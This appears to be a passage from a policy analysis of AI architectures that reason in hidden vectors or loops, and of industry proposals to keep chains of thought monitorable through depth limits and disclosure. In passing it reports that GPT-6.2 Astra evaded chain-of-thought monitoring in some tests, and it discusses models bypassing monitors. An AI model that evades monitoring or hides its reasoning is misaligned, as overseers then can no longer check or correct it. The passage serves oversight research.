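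A precise definition can also forbid designs that do little harm. For example, some models update their own weights slightly as they work through a text. In the simplest version, each update only makes the model better at predicting that text. Sheffield and colleagues find most such methods much less worrying than Coconut, but under their measure, a model that makes many of these updates while generating an answer has a very large depth. The measure also doesn't rule out garbled text. They accept this partly because they suspect that keeping written reasoning legible will be an easier technical problem if models stay shallow.

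An outcome rule would gain part of the advantage of acting early if it tested prototypes, and the disclosure proposal covers prototypes near the frontier. Hubinger's critic suggested combining a commitment on architecture with one on monitorability. The monitorability commitment could require companies to publish their test results without setting a minimum score. Companies would then have less reason to game the tests, and could include experimental ones that are too unreliable to decide whether a model may be used.

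*Loss of Oversight*, a report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues that the UK AI Security Institute published in May 2026, also recommends both approaches. Taylor and colleagues interviewed 25 experts and concluded that current oversight depends on features of AI systems that are likely to erode unless somebody intervenes. In a summary, Taylor recommends that developers keep measuring what models can do in a single forward pass and how well they can bypass monitors, and that they keep reasoning and memory in text where possible. Risk assessments should also forecast whether these properties will last, so that a safety argument doesn't stop holding without anyone noticing. The recommendations are the judgement of Taylor and colleagues, and not all the experts necessarily endorse them.

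According to Kahn, Daniel Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability and said that it would need "thoughtful technical specifications" as well as political will. Looped models need such specifications because a rule that only capped loops at four would permit a shared cache through which the hidden chain grows with every token. A usable standard has to define which steps count as readable, whether the limit covers a whole text, and which loop setting it applies to. NLS depth defines the first two, but the loop setting still has to be decided.

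### The pressure to loop more

A company that unilaterally keeps a low cap may lose customers to one that doesn't. Kahn reports that in some studies, looped transformers matched ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing power. The comparisons that match computing power more carefully, such as SMELT and the work of Schwethelm and colleagues, found much smaller savings or none. Another motive Kahn mentions is that hidden reasoning makes it harder for competitors to train their own models on a company's chains of thought.

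Olson argues in *Altman's Opaque AI Is creating a new security dilemma* that OpenAI chose this commercial advantage before a planned stock market listing and so started a race. One commenter on *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* expects every AI company to adopt hidden reasoning if it brings a real gain in ability, once they have fixed the immediate problems. The essay itself is only slightly more optimistic, and describes companies as unlikely to keep using readable reasoning for long if hidden reasoning proves much more capable.

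The essay also explains why the technical obstacles may be shrinking. Designs that pass a vector from each token to the next can't process a whole text in parallel, which makes pre-training inefficient. This matters less in later training, where models usually get feedback on a complete answer. Companies once used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for later training, but xAI appears to have used similar amounts for the two with Grok 4.

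Other considerations point towards a low cap even without a rule:

- Each added loop makes a training step take longer. Companies seldom train for more than six months, so a model that takes twice as long per step gets through half as many batches of text in that time. Larger batches make up for this only to a point.
- Pre-training data consists largely of human text, and a useful model has to produce text anyway. Reasoning in a very different form would add the work of translating it back.
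- Readable reasoning has commercial value. Customers use it to work out why a prompt failed, and companies use it to detect misuse.
- A model can review its written reasoning, find the mistake and train on a corrected version. One commenter doubts that this would work as well with vectors.

The essay predates Astra. If the news reports are right, its observation that nobody had made such architectures work at scale is out of date for looping. The other points still hold, and most of them apply more strongly to long reasoning in vectors than to a few loops per token. A company therefore has more reason to go from one loop to three than from three to 30, particularly because later loops have usually helped less than earlier ones. Better training methods could change that. In *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, the UK AI Security Institute reports that the experts it interviewed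 disagreed about whether hidden reasoning will become dominant.

Disclosure could encourage companies either to limit depth or to increase it. Verified figures would let a company with a low cap see that its rivals were holding back too, which would make restraint easier to keep up. But if the leading company reported that its best model had become six times as deep, its rivals would learn that added depth is useful. Redwood Research acknowledges that companies would give away some intellectual property but considers the public interest more important.

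### The response so far

No AI developer appears to have publicly adopted or rejected this kind of depth reporting, although one could have done so without much press coverage. OpenAI has endorsed some related ideas. In a 9 October statement, which appears in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it agreed that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". It also said it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. Those assessors could verify a depth figure if their contracts allowed it, but the statement doesn't mention depth.

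OpenAI made that statement while defending its firing of people who had been working on such a commitment. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers' open letter describes Balesni's work with other companies on commitments to preserve monitoring. Someone quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* says all three were central to efforts towards a standard across AI companies. Balesni had also publicly supported a proposal to avoid reasoning in vectors.

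The letter itself proposes a rule based on results, under which companies should not go ahead with developments that further reduce monitorability, whatever the cause, as long as they rely on it for safety. Read strictly, this rule would have counted against GPT-6.2 Astra, which evaded chain-of-thought monitoring better than its predecessor in some tests.
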